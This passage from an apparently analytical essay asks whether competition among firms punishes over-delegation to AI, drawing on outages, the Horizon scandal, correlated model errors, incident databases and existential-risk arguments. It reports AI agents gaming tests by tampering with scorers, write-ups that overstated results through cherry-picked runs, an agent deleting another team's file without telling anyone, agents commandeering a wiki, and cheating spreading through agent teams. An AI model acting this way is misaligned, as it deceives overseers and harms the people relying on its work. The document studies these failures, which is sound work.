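If human traders run out of capital during a long calm period, they cannot profit when the machines that replaced them fail together. Common-mode failures, which hit many firms at once, can therefore favour caution very strongly or not at all, depending on whether cautious competitors survive until the failure.

Suppose ten equally large banks rely on the same AI agent, and its failure wipes out 90 percent of each bank's value. Their market shares stay the same, so selection favors none of them over the others. If an eleventh bank of the same size had kept people in charge and avoided the loss, its share of the industry's value would rise from 9 percent to 50 percent.

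### One shock or many

Suppose delegating firms in an industry grow 5 percent a year faster than cautious ones but each face a 3 percent yearly chance of losing 90 percent of their value. If there are many firms and their failures are independent, the delegating group loses about 2.7 percent of its value to failures each year (0.03 × 0.9). It still grows about 2.2 percent a year relative to the cautious group (1.05 × 0.973 ≈ 1.022).

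If all the delegating firms share one system, the group gains 5 percent in most years, but in about three years out of a hundred it shrinks to a tenth of its size. The arithmetic mean, which adds up the possible results and weights them by their chances, is still 2.2 percent. But growth multiplies from year to year, so over a long period the geometric mean matters more. An investment that rises 50 percent and then falls 50 percent has an arithmetic mean return of zero, yet it turns $100 into $75. For the delegating group, the geometric mean of the yearly growth factor is

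$$1.05^{0.97} \times 0.105^{0.03} \approx 0.980$$

or a loss of about 2 percent a year relative to cautious firms. The group needs about 47 quiet years to make up for one shock, and shocks come every 33 years on average.

The number of separate systems makes a large difference:

| Systems that delegating firms use | Arithmetic mean | Long-run growth relative to cautious firms |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.2% | −2.0% |
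| Two, failing independently | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Three, failing independently | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| A separate one for each of many firms | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The middle rows assume that firms stay evenly divided among the systems. Two independent suppliers would be enough for delegation to keep spreading. Diversity among AI systems makes an industry safer but also removes much of the advantage cautious firms would get from a shared disaster.

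Shared failures also change what investors want. Spreading money across a thousand delegating firms protects an investor from independent failures, but not from a fault that hits all thousand. In this example, she would keep just under half her money in delegating firms and the rest in cautious ones under the Kelly rule.

These results depend on shocks being frequent and severe. If the yearly chance of a shared 90 percent loss were only 0.13 percent, the upper end of the rough range for ruin at automated trading firms, the delegating group would still gain about 4.7 percent a year.

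### Lasting until the shock

A negative long-run growth rate doesn't help cautious firms that close before the first shock. If the chance of a shock is 3 percent each year, there is an even chance that none comes for 23 years. If the two groups start with equal market shares, the cautious group has only about a quarter of the market by then. A shock at that point would raise its share to about three quarters.

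But firms have fixed costs, and investors lose patience. If cautious firms as a group cannot survive on less than 30 percent of the market, 18 years without a shock would eliminate them, and there is a 58 percent chance of going that long without one. The next shock would then hit every remaining firm. New firms could start again with people in charge if they can still find people who know how to do the work.

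### The quant funds in August 2007

Quantitative hedge funds use computer models to choose shares. In the second week of August 2007, the press reported that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had lost 5 to 30 percent so far that month. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses on the first two days.

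The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best. It lost money in the same week. They offered a tentative explanation:

1. A large fund or trading desk had to sell a portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages.
2. Its trades moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios.
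3. Those funds reached their loss limits and cut their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same direction.
4. On 10 August prices largely recovered, but the funds that had cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) added that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August, which left fewer buyers and sellers to absorb the trades.

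On this account, the danger came from how many funds were trading the same way, and no fund's model had to be faulty. Khandani and Lo imagine funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and bet against those with even ones. If many funds follow this strategy and a large one abandons it in a hurry, they all lose.

Competition had made the funds more fragile. As more money went into these strategies, their profits fell, and funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. Khandani and Lo argue that an agreement to borrow less would not hold, because each manager could gain by breaking it, and they expected an "arms race" in borrowing. This fits the competitive-displacement argument well, except that the funds competed by borrowing more rather than by removing people. Many long-term investors made money that month, while those who cut their risk partway through suffered most.

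### Cloud outages in 2025 and 2026

Competing firms often rent computers and software from the same few suppliers. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted many websites and apps. Two copies of a program that manages internet addresses had got out of step. One replaced new settings with old ones, and the other then deleted the old ones as obsolete. This left an important database service without an address, and Amazon's staff had to repair it by hand.

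The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 was larger and left 450 million users without email, according to Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026). Tsai's *Microsoft Outage* (2026) quotes a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saying it looked like one of the biggest outages ever. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden defect in servers that handled email traffic. The defect did no harm until planned maintenance and extra traffic from another Microsoft service coincided with the busiest part of the American day.

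The recovery partly resembled August 2007. As servers came back, waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Email traffic ran 85 percent below normal for nearly 18 hours, according to Rijo's *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail* (2026).

A single outage can affect direct competitors at the same time. Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that a power failure at one of Google's London data centres in October 2026 affected HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut. Google's service problems lasted about six hours, partly because misconfigured control software delayed the return of power. Customers annoyed with one of these banks had little reason to move to another. Haranas also lists several August outages of Anthropic's Claude,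 which would stop every firm whose agents ran only on Claude. The Microsoft outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic, among others.

Even firms with different suppliers can become fragile at the same time. AI models have found thousands of security flaws, and companies are hurrying to fix them. Deutscher reports that the US Director of National Intelligence attributed the outages of that November week to this increase in patching. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The defect at Microsoft did arrive in an earlier fix, but the flight stoppage that week began with a router.

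These outages show that firms share dependencies, but they were far too mild to change which firms survive. Eighteen hours is 0.2 percent of a year. Even a firm that made no sales during the Microsoft outage, and never recovered them, would have lost much less than it could gain from growing 5 percent faster. To cause anything like a 90 percent loss, a shared system would probably have to keep running and make serious errors, such as bad payments at hundreds of firms.

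### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using different AI suppliers protects firms from a shared mistake only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They took pairs of models, looked at the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

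| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more alike in their errors, and so were more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues as AI improves, firms that all buy the best available model will become more exposed to the same mistakes.

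Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interviews. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the firms' agreement in rejecting them may not all be error.

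Shared errors make it harder for AI systems to check one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. This is direct evidence for Catalini and colleagues' assumption that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check.

Newer work supports the same conclusion, though it tested older models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors moved together perfectly. Some models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could distort the figures.

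*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such results depend on what counts as independence. For example, two models might answer every easy question correctly and each get 60 percent of hard ones right, with unrelated errors on the hard ones. If half the questions are easy, each model scores 80 percent. Treating the models as independent based on those scores alone predicts that both will be right or both wrong 68 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 76 percent because the same questions are hard for both.

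This is a good objection to blaming shared training data, but it is less reassuring for firms. A difficult case that every model gets wrong can hurt all delegating firms at once, whatever causes the errors. Selection favors cautious firms only if people would have handled the case better. If people find it just as hard, the cautious firms will fail too.

Exam questions are also very different from business decisions, where firms give their agents different data, instructions and limits. Gong argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) that the danger to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern their AI agents. The paper is mostly theoretical, but its point seems right, since two firms using the same model with very different spending limits are unlikely to fail equally badly.

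### Failing in company

Managers may prefer to use the same system as everyone else even when they see the danger. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations can rationally ignore their own information and copy others. In the model, good managers receive correlated information about an investment, while bad managers receive independent noise. A manager who agrees with others therefore looks more competent, and shares the blame if the investment fails. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) found that managers in the model would herd even without this correlation, except in unusual cases.

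A manager might face a 60 percent chance of dismissal if her AI system fails alone, but only 10 percent if her competitors' systems fail too. If each system has a 3 percent chance of failing in a given year, her yearly risk of dismissal is 1.8 percent with an unusual system and 0.3 percent with the popular one her competitors use. If human control carries a 1 percent yearly risk of dismissal for slow growth, she will prefer the popular system to human control, and human control to the unusual system.

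Governments add to this incentive. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) describe a "too-many-to-fail" problem in banking. When a few banks fail, the survivors can buy them. When many fail together, there are too few buyers, and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Banks that expect this have a reason to take similar risks, and the reason is stronger for small banks because they can't count on a rescue if they fail alone.

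Rescuing the whole industry also takes away the cautious firm's reward, since the firm can no longer buy failed rivals cheaply. In the earlier growth example, a rescue that only reduced the shared loss from 90 to 80 percent would eliminate the delegating group's long-run disadvantage. Reducing the loss to 30 percent would let the group grow almost 4 percent a year faster than cautious firms.

Banks are a special case because their collapse can stop payments and lending. A government would have less reason to rescue a hundred advertising agencies whose AI agents failed on the same day.

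### Paying to be different

A firm gains most from using a different system when most of its competitors share one. If nine of ten online shops go down, the tenth can serve all their customers, but if five stay open, they have to share them. The reward for having a backup therefore grows as more firms rely on the same system, which should keep at least a few from doing so. Kim and colleagues cite a model in which firms may do better with an AI model that differs from their competitors', even if it is less accurate.

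Backups can also pay for themselves even if they attract no new customers. Haranas reports that New Relic, which sells monitoring software, estimates the average cost of a serious outage at $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, an 18-hour outage costs about $33 million. A firm that expected one such outage every ten years could justify spending up to $3.3 million a year to avoid it, though most firms are too small to lose that much.

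*When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some companies used telephone calls to stay in touch with customers and partners during the November 2026 outage. Whether they gained any business is unknown. The outage also disrupted firms that weren't Microsoft customers, so a firm whose own email worked could still have trouble reaching the people it dealt with. A fallback is most likely to win business where customers can switch within hours, as shoppers easily can. A hospital cannot change its records system that quickly.

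A second supplier protects a firm well against outages but less well against errors that models share. Firms could reduce these shared errors somewhat by choosing models that differ from their competitors'. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research which found that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. But each firm has to want a different model, and the same paper summarises 2021 work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring system can suit every firm that uses it and still leave society worse off.

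Staff who can take over from AI can protect against both outages and shared errors, provided that they stay in practice. If people cost ten times as much as AI for the same work, having them do 5 percent of it every day raises the total bill by 45 percent compared with using AI alone. Few firms will pay that for work where errors do little damage.

In catastrophe insurance, a shared shock does reward preparation, at least for a while. Khandani and Lo describe how too much capital drives premiums down until some insurers can't cover their costs. A disaster then ruins the weaker ones, and those with the largest reserves survive and charge more. Their high profits attract new insurers, premiums fall, and the cycle repeats.

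## Whether failures of AI delegation can be seen and traced

When Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026, hundreds of millions of people knew the same day. But if an AI system makes slightly worse decisions than the people it replaced, its owner may not find out for years. Customers, insurers, courts and rival firms can respond only to failures they know about. Whether failures will check over-delegation therefore depends largely on their legibility, meaning how easily outsiders can see that a failure happened, how large it was and that delegation caused it.

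### Why Knight's accident was easy to see

Knight Capital's orders moved share prices within minutes of the market opening. Every trade had a recorded price, so the firm could soon calculate its losses. Engineers could trace the cause to a software change made in the previous few days, but the public had to wait 14 months for the SEC's detailed account. CrowdStrike's outage was just as obvious, and so are most database deletions, at least to the firms that owned the databases.

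Bad judgement is much harder to spot. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans a year, and 3 percent of the loans its staff approve end in default. It replaces the staff with an AI system whose loans default 3.3 percent of the time. The lender now has 30 extra defaults a year, which cost it $600,000 at $20,000 each. But the number of defaults would vary by about 17 from year to year through chance alone, and by more when the economy changed. A manager who saw 330 defaults instead of 300 would have little reason to blame the AI.

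The lender could keep loan officers on a random tenth of applications and compare the results. At this size, it would need about 14 years of lending for a gap of 0.3 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A bank with a million loans a year would need about two months of lending, plus the wait for bad loans to default. Large firms can therefore find faults in their automation that small ones can't, but only if they keep people making some of the decisions. A lender that dismisses all its loan officers has no record of what they would have decided. It also can't tell which of the applicants its AI rejects would have repaid, since they never get a loan.

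Alchian's kind of selection can still work here, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the cause. The lender loses $600,000 a year whether or not it knows why. If the AI saves less than that in salaries, the lender will slowly fall behind lenders that kept their staff. Hidden failures are a bigger problem when somebody else bears the loss. An applicant who doesn't know that an AI misjudged her won't sue, and a regulator who hasn't heard of any such cases won't investigate.

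### The Horizon accounts at the British Post Office

The best-documented case of a hidden automation failure involved ordinary accounting software. In 1999 the state-owned British Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. Independent business people called subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office generally treated the difference as money the subpostmaster owed.

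Some of the shortfalls did not exist, because Horizon contained bugs. It took two decades for the courts to accept this:

1. In 2003 the Post Office ended the contract of Alan Bates, a subpostmaster who had disputed a shortfall.
2. In 2009 a trade magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Bates founded a campaign group.
3. In 2010 a court convicted Seema Misra of theft and false accounting, and sent her to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.
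4. In 2013 independent accountants reported that software defects had affected balances at 76 branches. The Post Office continued to defend the system.
5. In December 2019 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by 555 claimants, that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so.
6. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction and dozens of others. Parliament quashed most of the rest by law in 2024.

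By then, courts had wrongly convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office had brought. The public inquiry heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

Part of the explanation is that a shortfall looks the same whether the cause is theft, a typing error or a bug. The convictions were also spread thinly. Nine hundred over 16 years is about 56 a year, or one branch in 200 each year in a network of today's size, which is a believable rate of theft. Subpostmasters could see only their own accounts, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have cleared them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

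The prosecutions also produced misleading evidence that Horizon was right, because some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting so that prosecutors would drop a theft charge. The subpostmasters were extreme examples of the operators Elish described, who take the blame for a system they barely control.

Horizon is an imperfect precedent for AI delegation. The Post Office relied on the software to determine whether money was missing, but people decided whom to prosecute, and some of them had good reason to doubt the evidence. The Post Office also had no close competitor, so we can't tell from the case whether a market would have punished it sooner. A market might not have, because subpostmasters covered imaginary shortfalls with their own money. A private firm with the same fault could have looked more profitable than its honest rivals.

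The Department for Work and Pensions had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the reviews of those cases were still unfinished in July 2026.

Someone who disputes an AI system's judgement may find the error harder to trace than the Horizon claimants did. Horizon's faults were bugs that engineers could find and reproduce, and the claimants in 2019 relied heavily on error logs that Fujitsu had kept. If a language model wrongly marks a customer as a fraud risk, there may be no faulty line of code or log entry to find.

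### AI errors that surfaced late

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the government's automated system for penalising jobseekers. It had agreed to pay Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report. The government had already accepted the report when an academic noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. In October, Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee, and a corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model.

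That error was fairly easy to find, because anyone can look up a citation. If the model had instead given the wrong weight to a real study, the academic would have had to redo part of the analysis to notice. Invented references are probably the most visible sign of unchecked AI work, but they are poor evidence of how many less obvious errors get through.

Sometimes a company knows about a failure well before the public does. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the news came out in September 2026.

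### Write-ups that overstate the results

A firm that delegates research or analysis often judges the work by the AI's own report of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of how far to trust such reports. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of training AI, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had published and the models had not seen.

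Both models did badly. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method achieved no real improvement. Both models reported better results than these because they had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores.

Reporting only the best of several identical runs can make even a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score. In its working notes, Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were.

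Owen and Bye don't claim that the models meant to deceive, and think confusion or incoherent behaviour might also explain the problem, but the effect on a buyer is the same either way. Epoch caught it because its researchers read the models' working notes, checked every result and had a human method for comparison, whereas a firm that had dismissed its own researchers would have had only the write-up.

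The same group had a similar advantage in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Because Epoch still has employees, it could tell that none of the models met its standard for employees.

### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, and a buyer or insurer might hope to read a failure rate from them. The best known is the AI Incident Database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents it added from May to July 2026. Grouped more broadly, they were:

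| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Scams, political influence, sexual imagery and other misuse of fake media | 76 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Policing, moderation and other institutional decisions | 8 |
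| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

In about half of these cases, people used AI to deceive or abuse someone, which is unrelated to a firm delegating too much. Over-delegation should appear mainly in the last three rows and among the robots and formal records, although some of the agent cases are criminal attacks.

Atherton warns that these numbers can't be used as rates. Fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. They are in the database because Atherton came across reports of fake election videos and then searched the local press for earlier cases. The editors also add old events when they get to them. The 2026 batch includes a KPMG report from October 2025 that allegedly contained invented citations, and an Indian tribunal's ruling from August 2024 that reportedly relied on invented precedents. These dates don't show when anyone first noticed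 the errors.

A newer collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from sites where programmers post. An AI classifier rated 79 percent of them negligible or minor and about 3 percent (121) severe. Nobody has verified the reports. The large total suggests that the AI Incident Database's 11 agent cases are a small fraction of what users encounter, but the total also depends on how many programmers complain online.

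AI incident databases seem to omit financial failures almost entirely. In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) searched regulators' websites for cases since 2010 and found 20 algorithmic trading errors that they attributed to AI-driven systems. None of the 20 appeared in the four AI incident databases they checked. If the databases had covered 14 percent of such errors, a random sample of 20 would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one covered case. Some of the omissions may be reasonable, since a lot of trading software isn't AI in the usual sense. But anyone using these databases to study whether automation failures ruin firms would miss finance, which has the clearest examples.

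Banks and brokers report failures to their regulators, who usually keep the reports confidential. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the risk that publication might unsettle markets, expose trade secrets or help other traders exploit the firm. They propose a shared database that only regulators could add to, with fields for whether a person was supervising the system and whether its safety mechanism was triggered. Those fields would let researchers compare supervised failures with unsupervised ones.

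The proposed database would count only trades that moved prices by more than 5 percent or pushed volume more than 20 percent away from normal, so it would miss losses that build slowly. It would also leave out dates to protect firms' identities, so if one AI model caused errors at ten banks on the same morning, the database would show ten entries with no sign that they were connected.

### Duties to report

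Reporting duties now in force in Europe and America mostly concern severe harm, IT breakdowns or the most powerful AI models:

- *The EU's AI Act.* Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, major damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The act also has a reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.
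- *The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act.* Since January 2025, banks, brokers and insurers have had to report major IT incidents to their regulators, whether or not AI was involved. Gupta and colleagues object that the act neglects risks specific to AI trading.
- *California.* Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

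A New York law with a 72-hour deadline is due to take effect in January 2027.

California's definition covers catastrophes, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Knight's loss was less than half that amount. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

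The duties in the AI Act and California's law also fall on developers, who may never learn how a customer's system performed. Neither law requires the lender in the earlier example to tell anyone that its AI picks slightly worse borrowers. The EU's postponed duty for high-risk systems comes closest, of the rules listed here, to covering a case like Horizon today, because it can apply to breaches of people's rights as well as to physical harm. But a firm can report only what it has noticed, and the Post Office denied for years that there was anything to report.

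### Testing agents before they fail

Buyers don't have to wait for accidents if they can see how AI systems behave in tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that looks like success, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the range of results:

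| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. A manager who sees only completed tasks would miss this kind of failure.

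Differences this large could change what firms buy. If a firm gave its agents 1,000 comparable tasks a month and each instance of cheating cost it $100, cheating would cost it $800 a month with the best model and $62,800 with the worst. Developers would then have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, even if no customer traced a loss to it. In 2024, CrowdStrike's customers had no similar comparison and couldn't tell which security vendors released updates in stages.

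The figures are less precise than the table makes them look. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, according to Faisal, so a buyer can't be confident that it cheats much less than Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, so a firm worried about both cheating and hidden instructions has no obvious best choice. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason not to offend them.

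A low score might also be less informative when agents work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate reached 94 percent when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

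A firm that runs hundreds of agents together needs to test them as a group, as well as testing the model. Public scores can't replace that test, and the firm's customers can't learn from them how it supervises its agents. A borrower may learn that her bank uses a model with a low cheating rate, but she still can't see whether anyone checks its decisions about her.

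## Why selection among firms may not protect society

Even if everyone could see each automation failure and trace its cause, competition could reward careful firms only if the market survived. Knight Capital's collapse left its rivals, its customers and the stock exchange in working order, but a much larger failure might not.

The argument that selection can't guard against such a failure goes like this:

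1. Selection works by repeated trials. Careless firms tend to grow until a failure strikes, and then careful firms take their customers.
2. A failure that ended or permanently crippled the society in which firms trade would hit the careful firms as hard as the careless one.
3. No later round would follow in which customers could reward caution, so selection would have favoured carelessness right up to the end.

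The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), calls a danger of this size an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce what humanity can become. People manage most dangers by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and trying to prevent a repeat. Bostrom argues that this approach fails "when there is no opportunity to learn from failure", so precautions have to work the first time.

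He also expects markets to supply too little protection from extinction, because whoever pays for it captures only a small part of a benefit that goes to everyone, including people not yet born. Limited liability gives a firm's owners even less reason to pay.

Society can remain in danger even after selection has removed almost all careless firms. Suppose 100 firms run powerful AI systems. Ninety-nine are careful, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe for everyone. The other is careless and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. That firm accounts for about half of the total risk of roughly 0.2 percent a year.

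### Bets that nobody can repeat

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare such risks to a gambler's. A gambler who loses everything can't place any later bets, however good they would have been. If each bet carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, her chance of ruin is 63 percent over 10,000 bets and 95 percent over 30,000. People tend to prepare for a disaster only after they have seen one like it, and Taleb and colleagues argue that this habit guarantees extinction when the disaster is final.

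Taleb and colleagues propose that nobody should take an action that might do irreversible harm to a whole society until science is nearly certain that it is safe, and that the people proposing the action must supply the proof. The rule covers only harm that can spread. They would severely limit genetically modified organisms, for example, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. Where the rule applies, they reject weighing harms against benefits, because they count permanent destruction as an infinite harm, and any chance of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit.

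The main objection is that infinite losses make it impossible to choose, because every option carries some chance of ruin. Suppose delegating to AI has a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation, and refusing has a 0.001 percent chance because of a pandemic that AI might have stopped. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the rule can't rank them. Bostrom had raised a similar objection to the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate the chance of extinction, so under that rule we would assume that extinction is coming and enjoy ourselves in the meantime.

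Taleb and colleagues treat some natural risks as practically zero because the earth has survived natural variations for billions of years. That reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear war or engineered diseases, which are recent and which AI could make either more or less likely.

The claim that repeated risks lead to certain ruin also assumes that the risk doesn't fall quickly. If the yearly chance of ruin stays at 1 percent, society has a 63 percent chance of ruin within a century. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth every year, the total chance never exceeds about 9.5 percent.

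Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, which at least lets people compare a small risk with a smaller one. The rule doesn't always favour the most restrictive policy. He warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies, and that clumsy precautions could increase the total risk.

The argument about selection holds even if the loss is finite, as long as it ends competition, because no firm can gain or lose market share after that.

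### Losing control without a failure

One firm's AI system might cause a sudden disaster that affects everyone, perhaps by seizing or wrecking computer systems that other firms and governments depend on. A common-mode failure, in which many firms' systems fail at once from the same cause, could do similar damage. People could also lose control without a disaster.

Suppose a company's staff make 100 kinds of decision, and each year the company hands AI five that it has learned to make better than they do. Every handover raises profits and pleases customers, and the only companies that lose business are those that keep people in charge. After 20 years the staff decide nothing, yet the company has never had an accident or a bad year.

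Selection acts on differences in profit, and in this example every difference favours delegation. People in general lose the power to change what the economy does, but this harm does not appear in any company's accounts. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the economy might grow quickly even as the share of income that people earn from work fell towards zero.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a gradual loss of control, because humanity could survive and still permanently lose most of its prospects. He lists harmful economic competition among machine intelligences as one process that might cause such a loss.

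No society has gone through this gradual route, so the case for it rests on argument. Unlike a sudden disaster, it would give people years to object. Their ability to reverse it would depend on whether governments still answered to them and whether enough people still knew how to do the work.

### What a clean record can rule out

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, but the record is too short to rule out much. If each of $n$ independent trials has a chance $p$ of catastrophe, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95 percent standard, we can reject a value of $p$ only if it would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value we can't reject comes from

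$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred quiet years are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 3 percent. Bringing that limit down to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 quiet years.

Counting firms separately doesn't lower the upper limit on society's risk. If 100 firms each go ten years without a catastrophe, that makes 1,000 firm-years, which puts the upper limit at 0.3 percent per firm per year. But if all 100 firms run that risk, society's yearly chance of catastrophe is about 26 percent, the same limit you get directly from ten years without a catastrophe.

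These limits are not estimates, and the true risk could be zero. Engineers can make a stronger case for safety by testing a system and working out how it could fail, but their analysis might be wrong. Bostrom stresses that for very rare disasters, most of the risk may come from such errors. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. If the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and a 1 in 10 chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure.

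The historical record may be an even less reliable guide to disasters that would leave no survivors. Bostrom notes that the past could look safer than it was, because anyone who looks back at it belongs to a species that has survived so far.

### METR's review of Anthropic's models

The 3/n rule also assumes that earlier trials resemble later ones, which is doubtful when the technology keeps improving. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly as models get larger.

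Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

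If METR is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because a model incapable of causing a catastrophe won't cause one even if its safeguards fail. Suppose ten years pass without a catastrophe, but AI systems were capable of causing one only in the last two. Then $n$ is 2, and the exact formula allows a yearly risk of up to 78 percent.

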